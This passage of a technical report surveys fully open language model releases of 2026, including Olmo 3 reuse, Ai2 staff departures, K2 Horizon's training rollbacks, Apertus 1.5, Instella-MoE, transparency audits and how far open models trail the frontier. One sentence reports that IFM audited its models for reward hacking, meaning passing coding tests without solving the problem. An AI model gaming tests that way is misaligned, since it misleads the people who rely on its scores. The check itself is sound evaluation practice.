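The Google engineers also changed the model's design in a side experiment. Olmo 3 7B divides its attention calculation among 32 heads with 128 numbers each. The engineers used 16 heads with 256 numbers each, which suited their chips better. Training ran 12.4 percent faster, and the loss matched the original's for the 120 billion tokens they tested. Having a complete public run for comparison makes a change like this much easier to test.

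But Google had only written recipes for the long-document stage and for post-training, the least predictable part of the work, and had not yet run either.

Marin's 32B run, which borrowed from OLMo 2 but used its own data and software, is a looser example.

Most of the outside work that Ai2 highlights studies existing models instead of training new ones. Researchers have used Ai2's releases to investigate unintended behavior, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning and the reuse of human writing. Nathan Lambert, who led much of Ai2's post-training, recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students said they were building on Olmo. Some of them may learn to train models this way, but he doesn't say what they built.

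### Why the team broke up

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, resigned in March 2026. According to GeekWire, he wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to decide whether trying to keep up with those companies was a good use of charitable money.

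By May, at least ten former Ai2 staff, including what GeekWire describes as the core of the Olmo effort, had joined Microsoft's superintelligence team. They included Farhadi, the research leader Hanna Hajishirzi, and the researchers Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. People familiar with the situation also said that Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under the instructions of Ai2's late founder Paul Allen, had stopped providing an overall annual budget and now funded individual proposals.

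Lambert left separately. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he writes that he needed a new start and had not got a big post-training project going since Olmo 3. He also describes a strong financial pull towards industry and says he nearly took a job there. He planned to keep working on open models, partly because he thinks open post-training recipes are falling further behind.

*Olmo 3* lists 30 core contributors, and seven of them are known to have left: Lambert and six of the Microsoft hires. Others may have left without news coverage. Even so, Ai2 probably kept many people who knew how the work was done, including the senior researcher Noah Smith.

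Losing a few senior people can still matter more than you would expect from their number. Lambert recalls sending 40 percent more workplace chat messages than anyone else at Ai2 while coordinating the post-training of OLMo 2 and an earlier project, and his colleagues gave him an award called "The Cat Herder". He also says a big project often takes a year of building relationships before it succeeds. Code and data give a newcomer very little help with coordinating people and building those relationships.

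### What Ai2 did next

Ai2 had ample resources. On 7 May 2026 it announced a new cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, part of a $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) adds that Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned as a research lead.

In the same announcement, Ai2 estimated that exploratory work makes up 82 percent of some training efforts. If the same share applied to Olmo 3 32B, exploration would have cost about $12.5 million, on top of $2.75 million for the final recipe. A team that inherits good records can skip part of that exploration, even if it doesn't know the people who wrote them.

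Ai2 had by then finished Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some attention layers with recurrent ones. An attention layer looks back at each earlier token, while a recurrent layer keeps a compact summary and updates it with each token, which saves memory on long texts. Ai2 reported that Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3 7B on the MMLU exam after training on 49 percent fewer tokens.

Ai2 released the Olmicro models on 30 November 2026, more than six months after the departures, so they are better evidence of what the remaining team could do. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They use the hybrid design, were trained in the same three stages as the Olmo 3 base model, and come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints.

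Olmicro 2.7B scored 56.5 on a test suite Ai2 had built for Olmo 3. SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3B model, scored 56.7 after training on more than twice as many tokens. A trend line through the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. So the team could still train competitive models and forecast their results, at least at small sizes.

However, the 2.7B Olmicro model took roughly a thirteenth as much compute to train as Olmo 3 32B. Training it on 5.27 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2.7 × 10⁹) × (5.27 × 10¹²), or about 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. Ai2 pretrained it in about a week on 128 chips. The Olmicro models are also base models, so they provide little evidence of whether Ai2 could repeat Olmo 3's long post-training.

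Ai2 had started a new flagship model but had not released it. On 9 October, it said the next Olmo was in pretraining, with a hybrid mixture-of-experts design. Olmo-core 3, the training software released that month, is one of the systems used to build it. Ai2 planned four other releases for the week of 30 November: Olmicro, a research agent, a web agent and a multimodal model.

The new flagship will be a harder test because its design is new and Ai2 cannot reuse the Olmo 3 recipe unchanged. Success would still not prove that written records can replace people, since experienced staff stayed and Beltagy came back. A better test would be whether a team with no ties to Ai2 could train a new model of this size from Ai2's records.

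### What Microsoft published

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, published in June 2026, describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. Microsoft trained the base model on about 33.6 trillion tokens with 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. By the usual formula, that training took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than six times as much as Olmo 3 32B.

Microsoft discloses a lot about the design. It tested changes on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, because many improvements shrink as models grow. The number of layers fixes the other dimensions. For example, the width is the number of layers times 256/3, so a model with 78 layers has a width of 6,656. With rules like this, a reader can calculate the dimensions of a whole family of models.

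The MAI-Thinking-1 report also gives figures for rejected designs. The model has experts in every other layer. A version with experts in every layer, including one expert that processed every token, needed about 3 percent less arithmetic to reach the same loss, but it ran more slowly, so the chosen design could reach that loss in 82 percent of the training time.

Microsoft built its dataset from public and licensed sources and describes how it processed the data. It offers to share "technical details and learnings", but it announces no release of the weights, data or training code in the report's introduction. Outsiders can therefore copy parts of the design but cannot rerun the training the way Google reran Olmo 3's.

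Microsoft drew heavily on other developers' publications. Its model uses the attention pattern from Google's Gemma 3, a tokenizer from OpenAI, and Nvidia's method of compressing tokens before sending them to experts. Microsoft also adjusted the size of the experts to fit DeepEP, DeepSeek's public communication library. But its approach to data was very different from Ai2's. It used no open training datasets or machine-written text in pretraining, and no outputs from other companies' models.

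It is unclear whether any former Ai2 staff worked on MAI-Thinking-1. The report's title page credits "The Microsoft AI Team", and its table of contents has no entry for individual contributors. The first known departures from the Ai2 group were in March, so any contribution probably came late in the project. It may have been in post-training, which a Microsoft spokesperson named as part of the group's work. If more companies credit only a team, treaty inspectors will have fewer contributor lists for identifying people to interview.

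## K2 Horizon, Apertus 1.5 and Instella-MoE: three fully open releases of 2026

Olmo 3 and Marin come from the United States. In September and October 2026, a university institute in Abu Dhabi, Switzerland's public AI initiative and the American chipmaker AMD also released fully open models. These releases give some idea of how well open training now works at larger sizes, in other countries and on AMD's chips.

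### K2 Horizon

The Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), which opened in May 2025, is part of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. On 3 September 2026 it launched K2 Horizon, a family of six models. MBZUAI (2026) called them the largest fully open models in history, though Marin has since pretrained a larger one. The K2 models are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

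The parameter, token and rollback figures below come from IFM's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). The compute figures are estimates from the usual formula. A rollback returns training to a checkpoint before the latest one.

| Model | Active parameters | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 3 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1 |
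| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 43 |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 |
| 36B (MoE) | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 375B (MoE) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 40 |

Training the 375B flagship took half as much compute as training the 32B model. IFM's previous model, K2-V2, took more than either. It was a dense 70B model trained on 12 trillion tokens, or about 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *K2-V2* (2025) describes the model as the strongest fully open model of its time, better than Qwen2.5-72B and close to Qwen3-235B. Fully open projects had therefore already used this much compute by the end of 2025, and the main advance in K2 Horizon is that IFM could train a large mixture-of-experts model.

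IFM took much of the design from other developers. Its 3.7B, 7B and 32B models have the same depth, width and number of attention heads as Qwen3 models of similar size, and its MoE layers follow DeepSeek's. One new idea, in the 36B model, is to give each layer 64 ways of computing the values in attention, which are the numbers that a token passes on to later tokens. A router picks four of the 64 for each token. Late in pretraining, this model scored 1.2 to 3.7 points below the 32B model on four tests, with about a seventh of the active parameters. The two models trained on the same data, but the 36B model also has ordinary experts and another change to attention, so the comparison doesn't show how much the new idea contributed.

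IFM set its learning rates in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of active parameters, a rule fitted to small models. The 32B model has 4.6 times as many active parameters as the 7B model, so its rate should be the 7B model's rate of 0.0003 divided by √4.6, or about 2.15. That gives 0.00014, and IFM used 0.00015.

Small experiments were less reliable for choosing data. IFM trained 1.5B models on three mixes, and the one with the most instruction-style data did best, averaging 40.5 on 13 tests against 36.6 for the mix with the most web text. But when IFM fitted curves to many small runs and extended them to a 32B model, it predicted the reverse order, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mix and 55.1 for the instruction-heavy one. IFM therefore trained its large models on versions of the web-heavy mix. It did not train a large model on the instruction-heavy mix, so the forecast remains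 untested.

### Forty rollbacks

The flagship's pretraining was much less stable than Marin's 535B run, which used a similar amount of compute. A program checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss had jumped. This often fixed the problem, but 40 times the run had to return to an earlier checkpoint, once going back 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens.

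The worst stretch began near step 199,555, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and the loss spiked again at almost the same place. This kept happening until the run went back to step 196,000. It then passed the step where the loss had spiked, but new spikes appeared a little later. Near step 200,520, the run restarted from the same checkpoint more than forty times and got further only after going back to step 200,000.

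IFM deliberately put no limit on these restarts. If training repeatedly fails at one step, an engineer treats the checkpoint as suspect and decides how far back to go. *K2-Horizon* gives no rule for that decision. Gradient size doesn't help much either, since it rose noticeably only in the last ten steps before a spike.

IFM suspects that the spikes continued late into training because it kept the learning rate at its peak throughout. K2-V2's learning rate fell gradually, and most of its spikes came in the first 40 percent of training. The 3.7B model also trained at a constant rate but needed only one rollback, so other factors must matter too.

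### What IFM promised and what it delivered

On launch day, MBZUAI quoted an IFM director as saying that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. But IFM's download page *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* says that the final checkpoint was out and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". IFM's page for the 36B model, *K2-Horizon-MoVA-36B-A4B*, makes the same promise. Until IFM released these materials, the models were only open-weight.

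By November, IFM had kept most of them. *K2-Horizon* links to 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Three things are still missing or incomplete:

- IFM does not redistribute other organizations' datasets, such as Nvidia's Nemotron text, so outsiders must get them from the original publishers.
- It does not redistribute its multilingual data, which makes up about 7 percent of the pretraining mix. Some of this comes from collections that IFM or its partners assembled from many sources, so rebuilding it would be harder.
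- For midtraining and post-training, it released the programs that generate the data instead of the data itself, which came to 1.17 trillion tokens. Running them again would take a lot of computing and produce different text.

IFM delivered within about three months, but developers get most of their publicity on launch day and have less reason to hurry afterwards. Even a short delay matters when models go out of date as quickly as DeepSeek's V4-Pro did. Anyone counting fully open models should therefore check what people can actually download.

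The released testing code also lets outsiders check IFM's scores. IFM audited its own models for reward hacking, which can make coding scores misleading because the model passes a test without solving the problem. It also ran SWE Bench Pro, a software engineering test, without internet access so that the model could not look up a solution. The flagship scored 42.6 percent.

### Apertus 1.5

The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Apertus project with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They released the first 8B and 70B models in September 2025 after training them on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. At the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, training the 70B model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as DeepSeek-V3.

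*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project then taught both models to understand images and sound. The project trained the 8B model on another 4 trillion tokens and the 70B model on another 2 trillion.

The training software is a modified copy of Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The team kept the changes small by converting all images and audio into tokens before training. A 512-by-512-pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens and a minute of audio becomes 2,400, which the software treats much like words. Training ran at 5,474 tokens per second per chip, about as fast as with text alone. But the public image converter loses fine detail, which is probably why the models trail other open models at reading text in images.

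Apertus has stricter data rules than most projects. It uses only openly available datasets and leaves out material whose license forbids commercial use or requires users to share their own work on the same terms. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, and when they do, Apertus also drops copies of their pages collected before the request.

How much data opt-out filtering removes depends on how the team treats sites with no robots.txt file on record. Excluding those sites would have discarded about 96 percent of one large collection of web pages with images. The team instead removed only the sites known to have opted out, which discarded about 2 percent. Some image datasets don't record which page an image came from, so the team could not apply opt-outs to them.

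Apertus also uses a training method meant to stop its models from reciting copyrighted text. The models read some randomly chosen tokens without being trained to predict them, so they are less likely to repeat a long passage word for word.

### What went wrong in Switzerland

The first attempt to train the 8B model on images and sound failed, and the team discarded it. The team had doubled the original learning rate because small experiments favored this, but the result did not carry over to the full run. Most of the good English web text, mathematics and code was also missing, because team members had stored parts of the data in personal directories, nobody kept a complete list, and the launch program found only some of it. The loss on text eventually recovered, but the test scores did not.

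The team restarted with the original learning rate and the full data. For the 70B model, however, doubling the rate was the right choice. The team found this by continuing the old 70B run on unchanged data at several rates, which gave a clear answer within tens of billions of tokens.

The supercomputer automatically deletes old files from temporary storage, and it deleted parts of the prepared text in the middle of the project. The team could regenerate everything from its scripts. A program for removing leaked test questions also threw out an entire dataset because of one suspicious example, but someone noticed before training began.

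The project then stopped the 70B run at half its planned length because it wanted the chips for its next model. Xu and colleagues think this is one reason the 70B model is hardly better than the 8B model at understanding images and sound.

Newcomers could learn a lot from these mistakes, most of which have little to do with the science of language models. A newcomer with the code and the data could still lose track of files, and an experienced project manager who knew little about AI might have prevented some of the damage.

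### Instella-MoE and AMD's chips

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that AMD trained on its own MI300X and MI325X chips. The model has 16 billion parameters, 2.8 billion of them active. Pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half as much as for Olmo 3 7B. In AMD's tests, the base model averaged 76.7, compared with 70.1 for Olmo's.

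Most public training code is written for Nvidia chips and CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD has its own system, ROCm, and an open training framework, Primus, that runs Megatron-LM on ROCm. The Instella team therefore did not have to write a new training system, but it still needed an efficient way to move tokens between experts on different chips, which DeepEP provides on Nvidia hardware.

In an ordinary MoE layer, every step needs the result of the one before, so chips wait while tokens travel to their experts and back. AMD's method, FarSkip-Collective, changes the model so that some steps can start early with slightly outdated information:

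1. The router picks a token's experts using the token's state before the layer's attention step. The tokens can then travel while the chips compute attention.
2. The next attention step starts without the results from the experts that the router picked. The model adds them when they arrive.

This made pretraining 12.7 percent faster. To check whether the outdated information did any harm, the team trained two versions on 200 billion tokens. The average score was 50.38 with the change and 50.33 without it. Any harm seems small, though each version was trained only once, in a run much shorter than the real one.

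Other problems came from the MoE design and could affect a team using any chips. Instella-MoE became less accurate when the team trained it on Ai2's pairs of better and worse answers, although the same recipe had not caused this problem in a dense model. The learning rate at this stage was 5,000 times lower than in pretraining, but the software that balances the experts was still adjusting the router at its old rate. As a result, the first-choice expert changed for 54 percent of tokens. When the team switched the balancing off, it changed for only 5 percent, and the training improved the model.

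Reinforcement learning also needed a fix, because one program generates the model's answers and another trains on them. The two programs can send the same token to different experts, so training may adjust experts that had no part in the answer. The team used a published method that records which experts were chosen during generation and uses the same ones in training. Each reinforcement learning run used only 24 chips, which many universities could afford.

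### Borrowed data and experienced staff

All three projects depended heavily on earlier open releases. IFM used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to write most of its roughly 10 trillion tokens of machine-written pretraining text. The Apertus text mix includes collections from Hugging Face, Nvidia and IFM. AMD used Nvidia's web text, DeepSeek's tokenizer, and Ai2's data for midtraining and much of post-training.

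All three teams also had experienced people. IFM recruits from the world's leading AI centers, according to MBZUAI. It also reused K2-V2's loss monitor and method for choosing learning rates. Apertus lists 23 people in its core team, all at ETH Zurich or EPFL, and more than 90 other contributors, including over a dozen from the supercomputing centre. AMD designs the chips its engineers used, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary team could do the same on AMD hardware.

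AMD's team also had outside help. Liu and colleagues thank LLM360, an open research group that shares a Hugging Face page with IFM, and the makers of their reinforcement learning software for "invaluable support" throughout the project. Like Marin's team, they used public material but could also ask the people who had made it.

### What it would take to repeat them

Computing would be the largest expense. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations per second, pretraining the K2 Horizon flagship would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, or $3 million at $2 an hour, not counting the discarded work. An outsider would also need the missing multilingual text and engineers on call to handle the spikes.

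Repeating the extra training of Apertus 1.5 8B would be much cheaper. At the speed the team reports, 4 trillion tokens take about 200,000 chip-hours, or $400,000. The starting model is public, but the team downloaded many of the images from their original web addresses. Some of those links will stop working, so a dataset rebuilt later would not be quite the same.

Instella-MoE takes the least computation to train of the three, about 83,000 chip-hours at 400 trillion operations per second, though small MoE models often run more slowly. Someone with AMD chips could start from the published code and settings. Someone with Nvidia chips could reuse the data and settings, but would probably have to rewrite the code that moves tokens while the chips compute.

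No outside group is known to have rerun the training for any of the three releases. They are only a few months old, and IFM published its data and training code after the models, so outsiders have had little time to try.

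## What 41 model releases disclose and leave out

Ai2, Marin and IFM publish far more than most developers, so their releases don't represent what outsiders can usually find out. *What Carries Forward?*, an October 2026 audit by Md Sakib Ul Islam and S M Mehedi Zaman, covers a broader range of developers and examines what they disclosed about the pretraining of 41 releases from 17 model families.

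### How the scoring worked

Islam and Zaman took 24 yes-or-no questions from the 100 that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used to grade AI companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Fifteen concern the data's origin, processing and contents. The other nine concern computing, training methods, whether the model derives from an earlier one, and how far the training data overlaps with test questions. A release earned one point for each requirement it met in full.

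ChatGPT, using GPT-5.6, searched the developers' documents and proposed a score with evidence for each question. One author then checked every score against the sources, and the other checked them all again. The second check started from the existing records, so it was not independent, and agreement between separate graders was not measured. Almost all the sampled models have a technical report, so the sample probably leaves out the worst-documented ones.

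### What developers nearly always and almost never disclose

The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.2 points out of 24, and the 14 fully open ones averaged 16.1. The best open-weight releases scored 10, which was below the lowest fully open score of 14.

| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Training stages | 27 | 14 |
| Training objectives | 23 | 14 |
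| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| How it carried out each data processing step | 6 | 14 |
| Type and number of chips | 9 | 10 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Where to obtain the data | 0 | 14 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or kind of source | 0 | 3 |
| Total compute, and how the developer measured it | 0 | 2 |
| Length of the run, in days and chip-hours | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap with test questions, for every test | 0 | 0 |

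Developers usually disclose how much data they used, but this is little help to someone who wants to assemble a similar collection. Of the 37 releases that earned a point for disclosing data size, only five also earned one for disclosing the share of data in each language or subject.

A second audit, Türkoğlu's *The novelty exposed* (2026), found a similar pattern in a random sample of 40 of 64 eligible technical reports. Of these, 29 gave the number of training tokens, 12 gave the compute, and two described the data mixture well enough for others to rebuild it. Only the report on OLMoE, an earlier mixture-of-experts model from Ai2, did all three. Language models graded the reports, and no human checked the grades. The models often disagreed about data mixtures, so the count of two is uncertain.

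### What later releases lost

Islam and Zaman also compared 24 pairs of successive releases within model families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Altogether, the later releases gained 28 points and lost 38.

DeepSeek's first three releases each scored 6, and later ones scored 5, 4 and 3. V3 gained a point for disclosing its chips but lost two on data processing. V3.2 then lost the point for chips. V4-Flash lost another because DeepSeek did not state whether the model derives from an earlier one. A developer can earn that point by stating that it does not.

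Llama's score fell from 10 to 6 with Llama 2, then rose to 8 with Llama 3.1. Meta named seven data sources for the first Llama and gave their shares, such as 67 percent from Common Crawl and 4.5 percent from Wikipedia. For Llama 2, it described the data only as a new mix of public sources. For Llama 3.1, it explained its data processing again but gave just four broad shares: 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent multilingual text. An outsider could use the first Llama's list to decide which sources to collect, but the Llama 3.1 categories are too broad for that.

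Olmo's score stayed at 17 from the second generation to the third. It gained three points for disclosing its web crawler, subject shares and chips, and lost three for leaving out total compute, the computing provider and the model's origins. The missing compute figure would matter little to an engineer, who could estimate it from the chips and training days given in Ai2's report.

### What the scores do not measure

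The strict rules give no credit for partial answers. Meta reported that pretraining Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it got no point because it did not explain how it calculated the number. It also got no point for measuring how much its training data overlapped with important tests, because it did not cover every test. The strict rules probably explain most of the difference between the two audits on compute, where Türkoğlu credited 12 of 40 reports and Islam and Zaman credited two of 41 releases.

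All 41 releases scored zero on outside access to the data, even Olmo 3, whose training data anyone can download. The scoring rule requires the developer to name an independent organization with access, and publishing the data for everyone apparently doesn't count.

Fully open releases averaged 10.9 points more than open-weight releases. The grouping guarantees two of those points, which come from training code and obtainable data, because Islam and Zaman used the same two criteria to sort the releases. Another 3.7 points come from four questions about customers' data and licensed data, on which a developer can score by stating that it used none.

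Engineers trying to repeat a run can still learn a lot from some low-scoring releases, because none of the 24 questions covers learning rates, loss curves or failed runs. DeepSeek-V3 scored only 5, although its report gives the learning rate and batch size at every point in training. BLOOM had the lowest score of any fully open release, but BigScience's public chronicle of the run is probably more useful to an engineer than many of the things that earn points.

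### The largest companies

Wan and colleagues graded 13 companies on all 100 questions, which also cover risks, customers and use after release. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Only nine questions stayed the same and many became stricter, so the fall partly reflects harder grading. But some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

Companies did worst on the 34 questions about how they built their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 on these, and Mistral scored zero. The 13 companies averaged 15 percent on the properties of the training data and 26 percent on compute. The developers of the models that probably took the most compute disclosed the least about it. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies see compute as a competitive advantage.

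Releasing weights made only a limited difference to transparency scores. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both release weights, scored 32 and 26 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, including all 34 points on how it built its model, and was the only company to release training code. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose this much, but its model was small and well behind the frontier, so IBM had less to lose by disclosing.

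### What each omission costs an outsider

IBM also disclosed what it spent, which almost no company does. Its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good settings, $2 million for the final pretraining run and $2 million for post-training. Someone who received the finished data and settings could save up to $6 million. Other companies may divide their spending differently. Writer, an American AI company, spent $7–8 million, with about $6 million going to computing and $1.5 million to research and development.

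The table ranks common omissions from cheapest to most expensive to make good. The dollar figures assume $2 per chip-hour, except for IBM's.

| Missing information | How an outsider can replace it | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 6 × active parameters × tokens | Nothing |
| Shares of languages and code | Work backward from the tokenizer | Minutes to a day of computing |
| Whether a design change helps | Train a 1B model with and without it | $600 per run |
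| Data mixture | Compare many small runs | About $100 for Ai2's set of tiny models; $67,000 for each of Nvidia's 8B runs |
| Learning rate and other settings | Published formulas, then small runs | Up to the $2 million IBM spent |
| Cleaned and filtered data | Repeat the processing | $4 million for IBM |
| How often a run fails | Repeat the full run | The whole training cost each time |
| Private data and unrecorded reasons | Use substitutes or guess | Not recoverable |

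### Gaps that are cheap to fill

If a developer releases the weights, outsiders can read the number and size of the layers from the files. They can sometimes also learn about the data from the tokenizer. Developers usually build a tokenizer by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair, so the order of the merges depends on the text. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses that order to estimate the data mixture.

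Suppose one pair of characters appears 20 times per page of English and twice per page of code, while another appears 4 times per page of English and 30 times per page of code. If the tokenizer merged the second pair first, that pair must have been more common overall. With a share c of code, this means

4(1 − c) + 30c > 20(1 − c) + 2c

so c must be more than 16/44, or about 36 percent. Each merge adds more conditions like this, and a program finds the shares that fit them best.

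In tests with five known languages, the estimates were typically within a few hundredths of a percentage point. With five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, they were off by about one point. The method suggests that 63 percent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, and that 39 percent of the text used to train GPT-4o's was not in English.

These are the shares in the tokenizer's training text, which may differ from the model's. The method also fails if a developer uses another company's tokenizer, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's and AMD did with DeepSeek's. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes another approach that estimates the mixture from text the model generates.

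Approximate settings are often good enough. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports that the loss changes little near the best learning rate and batch size, and offers formulas for both. But formulas from different teams can disagree. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) says its team found only one explicit learning rate formula in the reports they reviewed. After a rough adjustment for a different schedule, that formula gave 0.00032, while the team's own small runs pointed to 0.00051. A poor choice can still make a run fail, as happened when the Apertus team doubled the learning rate for an 8B model.

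Testing a single design change at small scale also requires fairly little compute. Hugging Face tests changes on a 1B-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens, which takes eight H100s about a day and a half. Many developers don't publish such tests. Türkoğlu counted 73 claims that part of a model's design or training was new. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 came with no comparison. A reader who copies all the new parts may therefore copy some that do nothing. In Hugging Face's experience, small tests rule out harmful changes more reliably than they confirm helpful ones.

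### Gaps that need expensive experiments

Small experiments are a less reliable substitute for a missing data mixture. One reason, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), is that small and large runs repeat the same source a different number of times. If a collection of 10 billion tokens makes up a tenth of the mix, a run of 100 billion tokens uses it once, but a run of 10 trillion uses it 100 times. The mix that does best in the small run may therefore do badly in the large one. Ai2's limit of about four to seven passes avoids the largest mismatches, but the same work notes that no published formula for predicting good mixtures accounts for repetition.

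Developers also rarely disclose how much a result depended on luck. None of the 26 reports since 2024 in Türkoğlu's sample mentions more than one training run. This is understandable for pretraining, where a second run could cost millions, but developers also rarely report repeat runs for fine-tuning, the much cheaper process of training an existing model further for a particular purpose. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) covers nearly 300 model cards (the short descriptions that accompany downloadable models) for fine-tuned models. Three gave results from more than one run, and none gave the failure rate.

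Someone who follows a recipe and gets a worse result can't tell whether they made a mistake or had bad luck without doing more training runs. Collins's proposal that experimenters report their failed runs would help, and it would take developers almost no extra work if they already keep logs.

### Gaps that outsiders cannot fill

Outsiders cannot use experiments to recover a company's private or licensed data, or web pages that have since disappeared. If they use substitutes, they cannot compare them with the originals.

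When training data is private, outsiders also can't check whether it included the test questions, so a team may spend months trying to match a score that leaked questions had inflated. Outsiders can search public data for them with tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which finds exact passages in internet-sized collections.

The reasons behind a developer's choices are the hardest to classify. If someone remembers why the team rejected an earlier design, an outsider can ask or hire that person. Once everyone involved has forgotten, the developer has to rerun the experiment to find out, as an outsider would.

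## How far fully open models trail the frontier

Developers of fully open models disclose far more than their competitors, but their models are weaker. The size of the gap gives a rough idea of what outsiders can build from published material. Most published estimates compare the closed frontier only with the best open-weight models, leaving out the best fully open models.

### Turning scores into months

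No single test covers the whole period since 2024, because the older tests became too easy and early models score close to zero on the newer ones. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The units are arbitrary. Globaia explains that Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models are meaningful.

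The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. A 14-point gap is therefore about a year:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap / 14

Another method is to look up when a closed model first reached the weaker model's score. The two methods can differ by a few months because the frontier rises in steps. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which is close to fully open, scored 143.1 in June 2026, when the best closed model had 161.7. The formula converts this 18.6-point gap to about 16 months. Looking up the date gives 14 months, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 143.1 in March 2025.

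### Three lines since 2024

Epoch did not score the Olmo models or K2-V2, so the table places them by comparison with models that Epoch did score. The last column uses the date when a closed model first reached the same level.

| Date | Closed frontier | Best open-weight model | Leading fully open model | Fully open lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 126 (GPT-4) | 118 (Mixtral 8x7B) | First OLMo, perhaps 98 | More than 10 months |
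| March 2025 | 143 (o1) | 140 (DeepSeek-R1) | OLMo 2 32B, about 127 | 11 to 24 months |
| December 2025 | 153 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 146 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | K2-V2, 129 to 140 | 12 to 17 months |
| June 2026 | 162 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 151 (Kimi K2.6) | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 143 | 14 months |

The estimate for the first OLMo is the score of Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size from the previous summer. Ai2 announced OLMo 2 32B as the first fully open model to beat GPT-4o mini, which scored 127. GPT-4 had scored 126 two years earlier, and frontier scores barely rose over the next year, so the range for OLMo 2 is wide. *K2-V2* ranks its model above Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129, and a little below Qwen3-235B, which scored 140. Developers choose which tests to report, so these comparisons probably overstate their models' performance.

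The fully open models seem to have stayed a year or more behind the closed frontier, with no clear trend in the gap. They also trail open-weight models. An open-weight Qwen model had passed Nemotron 3 Ultra's score 10 months before Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### K2 Horizon and the changing index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. K2 Horizon's flagship had a reported score of 47 when IFM launched it on 3 September 2026. That was 19 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had scored 66, the highest so far, two days earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 4.1.1 of the index was in use on both dates, so the scores should be comparable. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 had scored 57 in July on the nearly identical version 4.1 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

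Size doesn't explain the gap to the open-weight models. In August, Willison reported that an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters had scored higher than K2 Horizon would with 375 billion (*Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026).

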